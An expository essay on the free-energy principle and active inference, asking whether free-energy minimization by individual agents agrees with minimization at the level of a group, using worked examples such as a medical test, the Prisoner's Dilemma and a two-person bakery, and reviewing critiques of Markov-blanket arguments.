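# Multiscale Free-Energy Minimization and Conflict Between Levels of Agency

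## Surprise, free energy and Markov blankets

The free-energy principle is a mathematical description of systems that keep their form over time, such as cells, brains and whole organisms. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and he and his collaborators have since extended it to anything that has a boundary and persists. According to the principle, such a system behaves as if it had a statistical model of its surroundings and kept its sensory states unsurprising under that model. Many proponents add that the principle applies at several scales at once, so that a body is the same kind of system as its cells, and a society the same kind as its people. Whether the members and the whole then work toward the same end is a further question, which takes a few terms from statistics to state properly.

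### Surprise and variational free energy

A generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states s that cause them. It is usually written as the product of a prior p(s) and a likelihood p(o | s). Summing over the hidden states gives p(o), the probability of the observation under the model. The surprise, or surprisal, of the observation is −ln p(o), so improbable observations have high surprise whether or not anyone feels surprised. Statisticians call p(o) the model evidence, which is why this literature often describes systems that keep surprise low as "self-evidencing".

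The sum over hidden states is the trouble. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a model with 80 parameters of ten possible values each, where the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search: pick a trial distribution q(s) over the hidden states, score it, and improve it. The score is the variational free energy,

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)].

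KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise, and the two are equal when q matches the exact posterior p(s | o) that Bayes' rule prescribes. As written, the formula contains the very quantities that are too expensive to compute. The same F can take another form, which needs only q and the model:

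F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)].

The first term is complexity, which is how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is accuracy, the average log-probability that the belief assigns to what was observed.

De Vries illustrates both forms with a small medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it is positive in 95% of those who have it and 15% of those who do not. The probability of a positive result is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.99 = 0.158, so its surprise is 1.85 nats (using natural logarithms). For a patient who tests positive, the exact posterior probability of disease is about 6%. Three candidate beliefs score as follows, also in nats, though the last digits may be off through rounding.

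| Believed probability of disease | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.18 | −0.14 | 4.32 | 2.48 |
| 1% (the prior, unrevised) | 0 | −1.88 | 1.88 | 0.03 |
| 6% (the exact posterior) | 0.06 | −1.79 | 1.85 | 0 |

The 95% belief is the familiar base-rate mistake. It accounts for the positive result far better than the other two, but its complexity far outweighs that advantage. No belief can bring F below 1.85, because that is the surprise of the result. Only a different observation could, such as a negative result, which has probability 0.842 and a surprise of 0.17. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that changing a system's internal states can only shrink the divergence, while changing its active states can only change the surprise. It interprets the first as perception and the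 second as action.

### Active inference as a way of building agents

Active inference explains behavior in terms of these two routes. To build a simulated agent, a modeler writes down a generative model that includes the agent's preferences, and the agent then infers and acts by lowering free energy.

Planning needs one more quantity. Variational free energy is a function of observations, and as Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, point out, it therefore cannot rank futures that nobody has observed yet. Agents rank plans, or policies, by expected free energy instead. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, write it for a policy π as

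G(π) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln p(o | C)],

where C holds the agent's preferences. The odd feature here is that preferences are prior probabilities. A preferred outcome is one to which the agent's model gives a high probability in advance. Modelers usually keep these priors fixed, so experience cannot argue the agent out of them, and the only remaining way to reconcile them with observations is to act. De Vries puts the preferences on hidden states rather than on observations, and splits G into risk (how far the predicted states diverge from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how uninformative the expected observations are).

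The patient's choice between taking the test and skipping it illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the patient has a preference only about whether an alarming result turns up. Skipping guarantees no alarm and provides no information. Testing produces an alarm with probability 0.158 and has an expected information gain of 0.016 nats. If the patient gives both outcomes a preference probability of 0.5, G is 0.677 for testing and 0.693 for skipping, and the lower score favors testing. If the patient prefers no alarm by 0.9 to 0.1, the scores become 0.437 and 0.105, which strongly favors skipping. The disease is just as likely in both cases. The model produces the foolish-looking decision to skip because the modeler attached the preference to the result rather than to the patient's health.

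Precision strictly means the inverse of variance, but this literature also uses the term for any parameter that sets how much weight a signal, a prior or a choice receives. Changing the patient's preferences from 0.5–0.5 to 0.9–0.1 made them more precise, which shifted the choice from finding out to avoiding bad news. Another precision, γ, sets how strictly an agent follows its own ranking of policies. Without habits, the agent picks each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−γG). The second patient skips the test 58% of the time at γ = 1 and 99.5% of the time at γ = 16, the value that Waade and colleagues use in their simulations. They also use a precision α for the final selection of single actions, and higher values again make behavior more deterministic.

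Most simulations of such agents use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Time runs in steps, the hidden states and observations come from finite lists, and each state depends only on the one before it and on the action taken. The joint probability under a policy is

p(o₁…o_T, s₁…s_T | π) = p(s₁) × ∏ p(o_t | s_t) × ∏ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, π),

with the last product starting at the second step. Five arrays specify the agent. A is the likelihood of observations given states, and in the medical example it would hold the test's hit and error rates. B gives the transitions between states, with one version for each action. C holds the preferences, D the prior over states (the 1% prevalence, for instance) and E a prior over policies, which amounts to habit.

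### Markov blankets and systems that already exist

The methods described so far can be used without a theory of what living things are. The free-energy principle is such a theory, or at least a very general description of living things, and it starts from the idea of a statistical boundary.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) traces the notion of a Markov blanket to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wanted to find the variables that matter for inferring the value of a given one. States b form a blanket between internal states and external states if

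p(internal, external | b) = p(internal | b) × p(external | b).

Once b is known, the external states give no further information about the internal states. In a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Kirchhoff and colleagues draw a seven-node network in which node 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and node 4 is another parent of one of those children. The blanket of node 5 is therefore nodes 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and node 1 is outside it.

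Friston adds directions of influence to the idea. Sensory states affect internal states but are not affected by them, and active states affect external states but are not affected by them. The usual example is a cell, with its surface as the blanket. Researchers disagree about whether such a blanket is a physical boundary or a feature of the scientist's model. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Baltieri (2021) summarizes a paper led by Jelle Bruineberg, distinguishing Pearl's instrumental use of blankets from what looks like a realist one in the free-energy literature. A reply, *The empire strikes back* (2021), argues that the two are the same construct in different mathematical settings, static inference in one case and random dynamics in the other.

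The second ingredient is a non-equilibrium steady state. A system subject to random forces is in a steady state when the probability of finding it in any given condition stays constant, even though the system keeps moving. A body whose temperature varies within a narrow range is a rough example. "Non-equilibrium" means that the system persistently circulates through its typical states, moving in one direction more than in the other. At thermal equilibrium, every such movement would be as frequent as its reverse. Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, identify the high-probability states with an organism's phenotype and treat the generative model as another interpretation of the steady-state probabilities.

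The argument from these ingredients to free energy is fairly short in outline. At steady state, the average motion can be split into a part that climbs toward more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. The blanket ensures that internal and active states respond to the outside only through blanket states. From this, de Vries derives that internal and active states drift toward lower surprise, apart from the circulation. The next step is an interpretation. If the internal states are read as the parameters of a belief about the external states, such as a mean and a variance, the same drift counts as minimizing variational free energy. De Vries says that the dynamics do not force this reading. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution, as Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Bayesian Mechanics*. Friston (2013) called his original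 version of the argument, in *Life as we know it*, a "heuristic proof", and concluded that internal states will *appear* to minimize free energy. Later versions that work with whole paths instead of states drop the steady-state assumption.

The free energy principle and active inference are different claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which by itself does not explain how to throw a ball. As mathematics, the free energy principle cannot be falsified, but a specific generative model for a specific animal can be. Waade and colleagues note that active inference can model behavior whether or not one accepts the principle.

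Even very simple systems can satisfy the free-energy principle. Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss two pendulum clocks hanging from one movable beam, which is a Markov blanket between them. The clocks' motions carry information about each other, so each clock "infers" the other in the thin sense that the formalism allows. They call this "mere" active inference and reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that weigh the future consequences of different actions. A group might therefore fit the principle without doing anything that resembles planning. Nor is a team of carefully programmed active inference agents automatically one agent, since the team would need a Markov blanket of its own.

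### Blankets within blankets

The best-known version of the claim about scale is in Ramstead, Badcock and Friston's *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018), which begins with an ensemble of cells, each behind its own Markov blanket. The cells can affect one another only through their blankets, so the blanket states are enough to describe the ensemble. If the interactions among those states are sparse enough, some of the cells will form a blanket around others, as the epithelium does around an organ. The same step leads from organs to bodies and beyond, with Markov blankets "all the way up, and all the way down". Each higher level changes more slowly, and the purposeful fluctuations of one level become fast random noise at the next.

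The picture also includes the claims that "the same variational, surprise-reducing dynamics must be in play" at every level and that the levels depend on each other for their existence. If the cells lose their blankets, the organ loses its blanket too, and vice versa. Kirchhoff and colleagues, writing in the same year, describe a tendency of the parts to integrate into a larger whole alongside a tendency of each part to preserve its autonomy. They acknowledge that their paper did not show that nested blankets emerge by themselves under the right conditions, which they left to separate simulations. By 2020, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues were describing the recursion as running "from cells to societies", and in 2025 Parr and colleagues still listed organelles and societies among the systems it covers. A year later, De Vries describes the recursion as conditional on suitable coupling and coarse-graining.

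Ramstead, Badcock and Friston say that the free energy of a large blanket must conform to the same principles as that of its constituents. This is weaker than saying that the two fall together. The free energy of a cell and the free energy of an organ are different functions, computed from different blanket states under different models, so a change that lowers the first may not lower the second.

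Waade and colleagues divide research on multiple agents into three scales. Work at the within-agent scale concerns what generative model a single agent needs in a world that contains other agents, for instance how many layers of "she thinks that I think" it should represent. Work at the between-agent scale concerns the interaction itself, such as how two agents with similar models come to synchronize, or how a population settles into camps with rigid beliefs. Work at the group-as-agent scale treats the collective as one agent, with its own blanket, observations and actions. This last kind is the rarest, partly because modelers know the members' generative models exactly, having written them, but have to reconstruct the group's model, if it has one, from what the group does.

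## What it means for two levels to agree or conflict

The claim that two levels "agree" can mean at least four things, none of which implies all the others. It cannot mean that a single quantity falls at both levels, because a cell and an organ have different free energies.

### Four kinds of coherence

A group has descriptive coherence when its behavior lowers its free energy under some generative model. De Vries gives three conditions that together suffice for this, none of which concerns the members' preferences: the group has its own Markov blanket, the processes inside each member run faster than the interactions between members, and the group has a collective steady state. The slow collective variables then drift toward whatever is most probable at that steady state, and the group counts as an agent "without introducing any new principle".

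Aggregate coherence holds when each member, by lowering its own free energy, also lowers the sum of the members' free energies, F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N. Some members may still end up worse off. If a workshop lowers its free energy by 3 nats by running its saws at night, and this raises its only neighbor's by 1 nat, the sum still falls by 2. Aggregate coherence also does not guarantee descriptive coherence. If the workshop and the neighbor meet only once, they have no collective steady state to describe.

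Suppose the members of a group receive different observations o₁, …, o_N of the same hidden state s, and each forms its own belief q_i(s). The group is epistemically coherent to the extent that some rule for combining these beliefs gives a result close to p(s | o₁, …, o_N), the posterior of an observer who had seen all the observations. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) simulated fish that slow down in darker water and follow their neighbors, without any of them estimating where the darkness lies. Heins then pooled the evidence in the speed differences within overlapping patches of the school to obtain a belief about the direction in which the water darkens. If such a belief is well calibrated, its squared error should on average equal the variance it reports. The average ratio of squared error to reported variance within patches rose above 1 in schools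 of 32 and reached 2.98 in schools of 128, so the pooled beliefs were overconfident in the larger schools.

Agents can share accurate beliefs and still produce a bad joint outcome. For example, two herders might pool their scouting reports and correctly infer which pasture has recovered. If each then does what looks best for their own herd and takes it there, the two herds together may strip the pasture bare.

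Unanimous coherence is the most demanding standard from the members' side. It requires the expected value of −ln p_i(x) to be lower inside the group than alone for every member i, where p_i is the member's own distribution over outcomes x. "Alone" must be defined in each case, since it could mean an outside option or what happens without an agreement. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies a criterion of this type to groups that merge their members' distributions into one. In these groups, whether every member can gain depends on the merging rule.

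### The Prisoner's Dilemma in nats

Two agents with two actions each are enough for a conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) uses a version in which each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator receives 1.

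Active inference needs preferences in the form of probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them. It gives an outcome o with payoff u(o) the probability

p(o) = exp(u(o)) / Σ exp(u(o′)),

where the sum runs over all four outcomes. Here the sum is e⁴ + e³ + e² + e¹ ≈ 84.8, and its logarithm is 4.44. The surprise of an outcome, −ln p(o), is therefore 4.44 minus the payoff. Mutual cooperation costs each player 1.44 nats and mutual defection costs each 2.44. When only one defects, the defector has a surprise of 0.44 and the cooperator 3.44. The game has no hidden states for the players to learn about once they see the outcome, so free energy and surprise coincide, and the expected free energy of an action is just the average surprise of its outcomes under these preferences.

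Defecting lowers a player's surprise by 1 nat whatever the other does, from 1.44 to 0.44 against a cooperator and from 3.44 to 2.44 against a defector. In both cases it raises the other player's surprise by 2 nats. If both players start by cooperating, the first defection raises the pair's total from 2.88 to 3.88, and the second raises it to 4.88. Both players know the game perfectly well, and each defection correctly minimizes the defector's own free energy, so aggregate coherence fails here without any error of inference. In the repeated games that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, the players' total expected free energy likewise did not always reach its minimum.

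Now suppose that the players can sign an enforceable contract to cooperate, and that without one both would defect. Each gains 1 nat by signing, so the contract is unanimously coherent. It is still not aggregately coherent, because either player could lower its own free energy by another nat by breaking the contract, while raising the other's by 2. This is why the contract has to be enforceable. Because both players gain, the sum of their free energies is lower than it would be without the contract, but their own minimization would not keep it there.

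### How a pair can minimize surprise in a state that both members disprefer

Suppose the two play the game repeatedly without a contract and settle into defection, with each cooperating by accident in 2% of rounds, independently of the other. Over many rounds, both defect about 96% of the time and both cooperate 0.04% of the time. The frequencies of the pair's joint outcomes also form a probability distribution, which gives every outcome a second surprise value.

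| Outcome | Each member's surprise under its preferences | Sum for the pair | Surprise under the pair's long-run statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.44 and 1.44 | 2.88 | 7.82 |
| One defects | 0.44 and 3.44 | 3.88 | 3.93 |
| Both defect | 2.44 and 2.44 | 4.88 | 0.04 |

The last two columns rank the outcomes in opposite orders. If both players happen to cooperate in one round and then return to defection one at a time, the pair's surprise under its long-run statistics falls from 7.82 to 3.93 to 0.04. Over the same rounds, the sum of the members' surprises under their preferences rises by 2 nats. An observer who knew only the long-run statistics could describe the pair as an agent that "expects" mutual defection and corrects any departure from it.

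This is why descriptive coherence is easy to achieve. The statistics that define the group's surprise come from the behavior they are supposed to explain, so a pair that had settled on cooperation, or on taking turns at exploiting each other, would have qualified just as easily. The pair must still meet the other conditions, in particular the one about a Markov blanket. A modeler can also make the description easier to falsify by specifying in advance what the group infers and from which evidence, as Heins did with the fish. When he shuffled the speeds among fish within each patch, the accuracy of the inferred direction dropped to near zero, which shows that the inference relied on where the slower and faster fish were. If the accuracy had survived the shuffling, that would have counted against his account of the school. There is no comparable test of the claim that the two defectors minimize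 surprise relative to their own habits.

### Adding free energies across agents

The sum column in the table assumes that one agent's nats can be added to another's. This assumption has two difficulties, one about statistical dependence and one about units.

Adding surprises amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is correct for independent events. Members of a group are often not independent. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, consider two agents who look at the same object and form private perceptual states z₁ and z₂. Their collective free energy is the sum of the individual ones minus the expected value of an interaction term,

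V = ln [p(z₁, z₂) / (p(z₁) p(z₂))],

which measures how much better a common cause explains the pair of states than two separate causes would. Some round numbers give an idea of the size. Let the object be a cup or a ball with equal probability, and let each agent recognize it correctly 90% of the time. If the agents end up in matching states, V is 0.49 nats, and the plain sum makes the pair look worse than it is by that amount. If their states differ, V is −1.02, and the plain sum leaves out a full nat of disagreement. With more than two agents, Taniguchi and colleagues add up the interactions of all pairs and divide by N − 1.

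This correction doesn't apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no private perceptual states. But adding the players' surprises is odd for a related reason, because both refer to the same outcome and the sum treats it as two. The sum can still rank outcomes, since up to a constant it equals the surprise of a single imaginary agent whose preference distribution is proportional to the product of the players' distributions. That agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 53% and mutual defection 7%. The calculation doesn't establish whether such an agent exists.

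The problem of units is harder to repair. If we multiply one player's payoffs by 3 before applying the softmax, that player ranks the four outcomes as before and still does best by defecting. But its preferences become more precise, and its surprises are now 0.05, 3.05, 6.05 and 9.05 nats, from best outcome to worst. Mutual cooperation now gives a total surprise of 4.49 nats, while the outcome in which this player exploits the other gives 3.49. The sum now favors exploitation instead of cooperation, only because one player's preferences are more precise. Economists know this as the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, and expressing everything in nats does not solve it. One could estimate each player's precision from how consistently it chooses, but it is hard to see why a more consistent player's interests should count for more.

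A designer can sometimes choose the units. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, simulated highway traffic in which "gatekeeper" programs assess the risk of a vehicle's driving policy and intervene when the risk is too high. The programs add up the free energies of neighboring vehicles, so they could stop a vehicle from speeding up even when speeding up would lower its own free energy. To set the precision of the preferences, a stakeholder states how much more desirable the smallest loss is than the largest. An answer of "twenty times" makes the range of losses ln 20, or about 3 nats, the same as the spread between the best and worst outcomes in the original dilemma. This works when one stakeholder scores all the vehicles by one formula. Two people with different aims have no such stakeholder, and setting both their scales to 3 nats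 would be a convention about fairness rather than a measurement.

### Whether the sum is the right objective for a group

Even with agreed units, the sum ignores how free energy is distributed among the players. It ranks the exploitation of one player (3.88) as better than mutual defection (4.88), although the exploited player gets the worst outcome in the game. A group that judged itself by its worst-off member would prefer mutual defection. *Free-Energy Equilibria* uses joint minimization more modestly, as a benchmark for what agents reach by minimizing separately. The sum can show how much the members lose by acting separately even if no group actually minimizes it.

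Another option is to give the group its own objective. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, placed two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each had one private target and one target that it shared with its partner, and one agent sensed its surroundings much better than the other. For the group, they ran many copies of the pair and defined free energy as the divergence between where all the agents were, relative to the food source in their own copy, and a bell curve centered on that source. This is not the sum of the agents' free energies, and improvement at one level did not always bring improvement at the other. When the weaker agent could learn from its partner's movements, it converged on a target faster, but the group's free energy did not appear to fall, since both agents still went for private targets about as often as the shared one.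 When both agents instead gave up their private targets, the group's free energy fell, but the weaker agent converged more slowly than it had when it could learn from its partner. With both changes together, the weaker agent and the group both did better. The group's result depends on the modelers' choice of bell curve.

In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) propose a collective free energy over possible coalitions, where each coalition's energy includes gains and losses beyond those of its separate members. They state that the minimum of this collective free energy corresponds to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than a little by changing only its own behavior. If this held generally, the choice of group objective would matter less, because the group's optimum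 would also be stable for its members. However, their proof limits how far one agent's change can lower the *coalition's* energy, and they then assert a similar limit for that agent's *own* free energy without a step connecting the two. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why that step is needed, since mutual cooperation minimizes the pair's total free energy, but each player can lower its own by a full nat by defecting.

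### Two things called a prior

The preferences and the long-run frequencies in the dilemma are different distributions, though writers on free energy call both priors. The frequencies describe a system that already exists, while a modeler specifies the preferences to build an agent. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) rewrites the objective of a utility maximizer with limited information-processing capacity as keeping predicted states close to a "prior preference distribution". An ordinary utility function can be put in that form, and a person's utility function doesn't specify how often they get what they want, so a "prior" over preferences need not describe how often the preferred states occur.

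For single organisms, there is a reasonable case for treating the states a system regulates toward and the states it is usually in as the same. A human body regulates toward a temperature near 37 °C and is usually close to it, and bodies for which the two differ greatly tend not to survive. The match is still loose, since people with chronic pain are often in a state they don't prefer. For groups, the argument is much weaker. Two people may stay stuck in mutual defection for years, and there may be no process that removes pairs whose habits suit their members badly.

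A defender of the single prior could define the players' preferences as whatever they regularly bring about, so that habitual defectors prefer mutual defection. This removes the conflict between the levels only by definition, and we lose the explanation for why the players defect. They defect because each ranks exploiting the other above cooperating and ranks being exploited last. A distribution based on how often each outcome occurs doesn't contain this ranking, and under it a lone cooperator and a lone defector are equally surprised. Preferences might also adapt over time to what is familiar, in which case the players would come to like their situation without having improved it. Offering them the enforceable contract would help distinguish these possibilities. Players with the original preferences would sign it, even though it commits them to an outcome they have almost never experienced,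 while players who had come to prefer what usually happens would refuse.

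## When a group has a boundary of its own

A pair of habitual defectors, a school of fish, or a company counts as an agent only if it also has a Markov blanket. In a bakery with two employees, for example, a clerk sells bread at the counter, a baker works the oven in the back, and the two pass order slips to each other. Each employee has a blanket of senses and actions. To find the bakery's blanket, de Vries sorts these senses and actions by whether they face outward or inward. Hearing a customer and handing over a loaf face outward, while writing and reading slips face inward. The outward-facing states of all members together form the group's blanket. The group's interior contains everything else about the members and whatever carries messages between them, such as the slips.

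### From blanketed members to a blanketed group

The argument that the bakery is then an active inference agent rests on de Vries's three conditions. The first, which should secure the group's blanket, is that members influence each other only through their own blankets. The clerk writes a slip, the slip lies on the table, and the baker reads it. This condition rules out members whose internal states are wired together directly. It also rules out a more ordinary case, in which customers can lean over the counter and rearrange the slips. The slips are part of the bakery's interior, so the outside world may reach them only through the clerk's and the baker's own senses and actions, and the customers would be bypassing these. A school of fish always has this problem, because the water that carries signals between the fish is continuous with the water around them.

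The second premise is that each member's own inference settles faster than the exchanges between members. Averages can then replace the fast fluctuations inside each member, and a few slow variables can describe the group, though finding those variables is a separate problem. A clerk who needs all afternoon to decide how many loaves to order, while new slips arrive every few minutes, would violate this premise. The third premise is that the group as a whole has a steady state, which excludes a bakery in its opening months or one going bankrupt.

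The rest is the argument for a single system, applied at the group's scale. Let z stand for all the variables at that scale, including the external ones. If the steady state has density p(z), the average motion can be written as

f(z) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(z),

where Γ, the strength of the random forces, governs the climb toward more probable states, and Q, an antisymmetric matrix, governs the circulation. Now keep only the part of the motion that concerns the group's internal and active states, α. By the first premise, this part does not depend directly on the external states, so averaging over them leaves it unchanged. The result, apart from circulation, is

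dα/dt ∝ ∇ ln p(y, u, s),

with the gradient taken over α, and with y, u and s for the group's sensory, active and internal states. Going uphill in log-probability is going downhill in surprise, which gives the group-level gradient flow.

The members' own free energies do not appear in this derivation. Two thermostats with the right connections would satisfy its premises as well as two bakers would. A group-level gradient flow is therefore not evidence that the members' free energies are falling.

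### What the simulations put in and what came out

Friston tried to show a boundary forming in a simulation he called a primordial soup. It contains 128 particles, each with a position, a velocity and three chaotically varying "electrochemical" states. Particles within a short distance affect one another's electrochemical states, except that a third of the particles, chosen at random, cannot influence the states of others. Particles repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly when their states are synchronized. An outside force pulls everything toward the center, and for most settings the particles settle into a jostling clump after about 1,000 simulated seconds.

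To find a blanket in the clump, Friston recorded which particles had come close enough to interact during the last 256 of 2,048 seconds. He ranked them by how densely interconnected they were and defined the top eight as internal. The usual rule of parents, children and children's other parents then gave a blanket of 38 particles and left 82 as external. This procedure would produce a blanket for any eight particles, so finding one was not informative in itself. But the spatial arrangement did emerge, with the internal particles close together, active particles around them and sensory particles facing outward. The particles that could not influence others drifted to the edge, and none was ever internal, although ranking by interconnection already made them less likely to be chosen.

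Friston then tested whether the internal particles' states predicted the motion of the external ones. For five of the 82 external particles, the prediction was better than the best one he obtained after running the external motion backward in time, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005). So the inside and the outside carried information about each other. A Markov blanket requires this dependence to disappear once the blanket's state is known. Friston inferred that it did from which particles could interact, but didn't measure it. His last experiment is more persuasive evidence of organization. When he prevented the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing their neighbors, the structure fell apart within 512 seconds. A later monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), grouped the particles of this soup into larger, slower units, then grouped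 those units again.

In the soup, a blanket forms around particles. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) starts instead with 16 simulated cells that already have blankets, and tests whether they form a larger one. A cell can be internal, active or sensory, and each type releases its own chemical signal, which fades with distance. Each cell has to infer its own type, and all cells share the same prior beliefs about what each type should sense. An internal cell expects signals only from internal and active cells, a sensory cell expects them only from sensory and active cells, and an active cell expects signals from all three types.

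This prior, built into every cell, is the dependency pattern of a Markov blanket. It doesn't specify how many cells of each type there should be or where they should go. The cells determined both by moving and signaling until their predictions came true, and ended up with an internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. The simulation had no environment, so there was nothing beyond the sensory cells.

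The second simulation had 16 groups of 16 cells, and each cell also had a prior about its group's role in the whole. Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like it on average. The cells in the full group quickly took on different local types, and more slowly converged on the inference that their group was an active one. Palacios and colleagues describe the priors as "carefully crafted" and do not think that every collection of free-energy minimizers would organize itself this way. They report that random differences in the cells' starting positions did not change the result of the first simulation. They also report that cells starting too far from the final arrangement may never form a bounded structure, which is consistent with the first finding if cells only have to start reasonably close to that arrangement.

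The two levels agree in these simulations because the modelers gave every cell the same expectations. A cell's free energy is lowest when the others behave as its model predicts, and the others have the same model, so the group's structure suits all its members. Ramstead and colleagues, writing in the same year, describe a shared generative model as the usual basis for simulations of this kind. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) still attributes some autonomy to each nested level, but that autonomy makes little difference to the cells of Palacios and colleagues, because their goals don't differ. Modelers could introduce a conflict by giving several cells a strong prior for being the one in the middle. Palacios and colleagues suggested that later work block the formation of the higher-level blanket and compare the free energy with and without it.

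### Why a missing link is not yet a blanket

The first premise concerns which states influence which, whereas a Markov blanket is defined by probabilities. De Vries writes that the sparse pattern of influence ensures the statistical separation, but Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) proved with counterexamples in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither condition implies the other.

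A numerical version of the bakery shows how this can happen. Let y be the demand on the street, b the number of orders at the counter and x the activity of the oven, all measured as deviations from their averages:

dy/dt = −y + noise

db/dt = −b + 2y + noise

dx/dt = −x + 2b + noise

The three noises are independent and equally strong, and demand affects the oven only through the counter. In the steady state, demand and oven activity have a correlation of 0.33. If the counter were a Markov blanket, this correlation would be zero among moments with the same number of orders, but it is −0.21. The oven responds with a delay, so its current activity partly reflects how busy the counter was earlier. When the oven is very active, more of the current orders are probably left over from before, and fewer reflect new demand. The counter's present state does not contain this history, so demand and oven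 activity remain correlated even when the number of orders is held fixed.

Biehl and colleagues found further errors in the 2013 proof. At one point it infers that two distributions are equal because the divergence between them has zero gradient, but a divergence can have zero gradient without being zero. They also showed that the proof's central lemma is false as stated. Some later versions add an assumption that removes circulation between the different groups of states. Together with the original pattern of influence, this has the odd consequence that sensory states no longer affect internal states directly. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They accepted some of the observations as correct but held that none of them confounds the principle. Biehl and colleagues exempted models that assume free-energy-minimizing agents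 from the start, as most simulations in this field do. The errors matter for the claim that such agents arise wherever there is a blanket.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how often weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest ones that can be out of equilibrium, meet the conditions. Only a very narrow range of parameters gave both a Markov blanket and no circulation between inside and outside. To qualify, a system and its surroundings had to act on each other symmetrically. In the bakery, the counter would be an exact blanket if the oven and counter affected each other equally strongly, the counter and street did too, and all these influences were weak enough for the system to settle. But a small bakery does not influence demand as much as demand influences the bakery. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when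 you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the expectation that blankets arise automatically to networks without feedback loops, where one can identify the blanket from the arrows.

Aguilera and colleagues have a second objection, which would apply even to systems with a perfect blanket. The principle concerns averages, such as how the oven is changing on average across all the moments when the counter has ten orders. On a particular afternoon with ten orders, what the baker does next also depends on the previous hour, which the average leaves out. Similarly, they argue, we can infer little about what one animal will do from the fact that a population maximizes fitness on average.

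The replies conceded a fair amount. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) welcomed the critique and discussed how the ambiguity had arisen in earlier papers, but thought Aguilera and colleagues had misread the relation between surprise and free energy at their minima. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel wrote that the claim that there is, in general, no circulation across the boundary is a "not completely faithful" reading of the principle.

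Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) object that the literature confuses a statistical tool with a real boundary, which also matters a great deal for groups. If a Markov blanket is only a feature of a model, a company can have one in one model and lack it in another without either model being wrong. If it is a real boundary, we need evidence for it beyond the fact that a modeler drew it. Raja and colleagues (2021) worried that one can draw a blanket around almost anything after the fact and then redescribe that thing's behavior as inference.

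### Blankets over whole histories

If the problem is that a boundary's present state omits its past, we can include the past. The path-based version of the free-energy principle does this by requiring the external and internal histories to be independent given the blanket's entire history. The counter meets this requirement because, once we have its complete record, the oven's record adds no information about demand.

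Beck and Ramstead, in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, adopt this version and give up much of the older one. They say that systems whose influences have a blanket structure do not generally have a blanket in their steady state, and that finding a blanket shows only that one can divide the system into two interacting parts. Sakthivadivel (2025), in *Remarks on the mathematics of the free energy principle*, derives a gradient flow for histories, using free energy summed over time instead of free energy at an instant. This removes the need for a steady state, so a growing bakery is no longer excluded. However, the derivation assumes that the system follows a path on which the belief it encodes matches the true posterior. It therefore shows how to describe good inference, but not whether a given group achieves it.

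The path-based version also requires that no single boundary variable respond to both the inside and the outside. Beck and Ramstead write their equations so that one may, and in this general form the independence does not follow. Suppose the clerk and a customer haggle, and we record only the price, which moves up or down with the sum of their pressures. If the price does not move and we learn that the customer is pushing hard, we can infer that the clerk is pushing equally hard the other way. Knowing the complete history of the price therefore makes the two sides informative about each other. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. Friston's division of the blanket avoids the problem, provided the noises are independent, because internal states do not affect sensory states and external states do not affect active ones. In the shop, this would mean recording the clerk's offers and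 the customer's bids separately.

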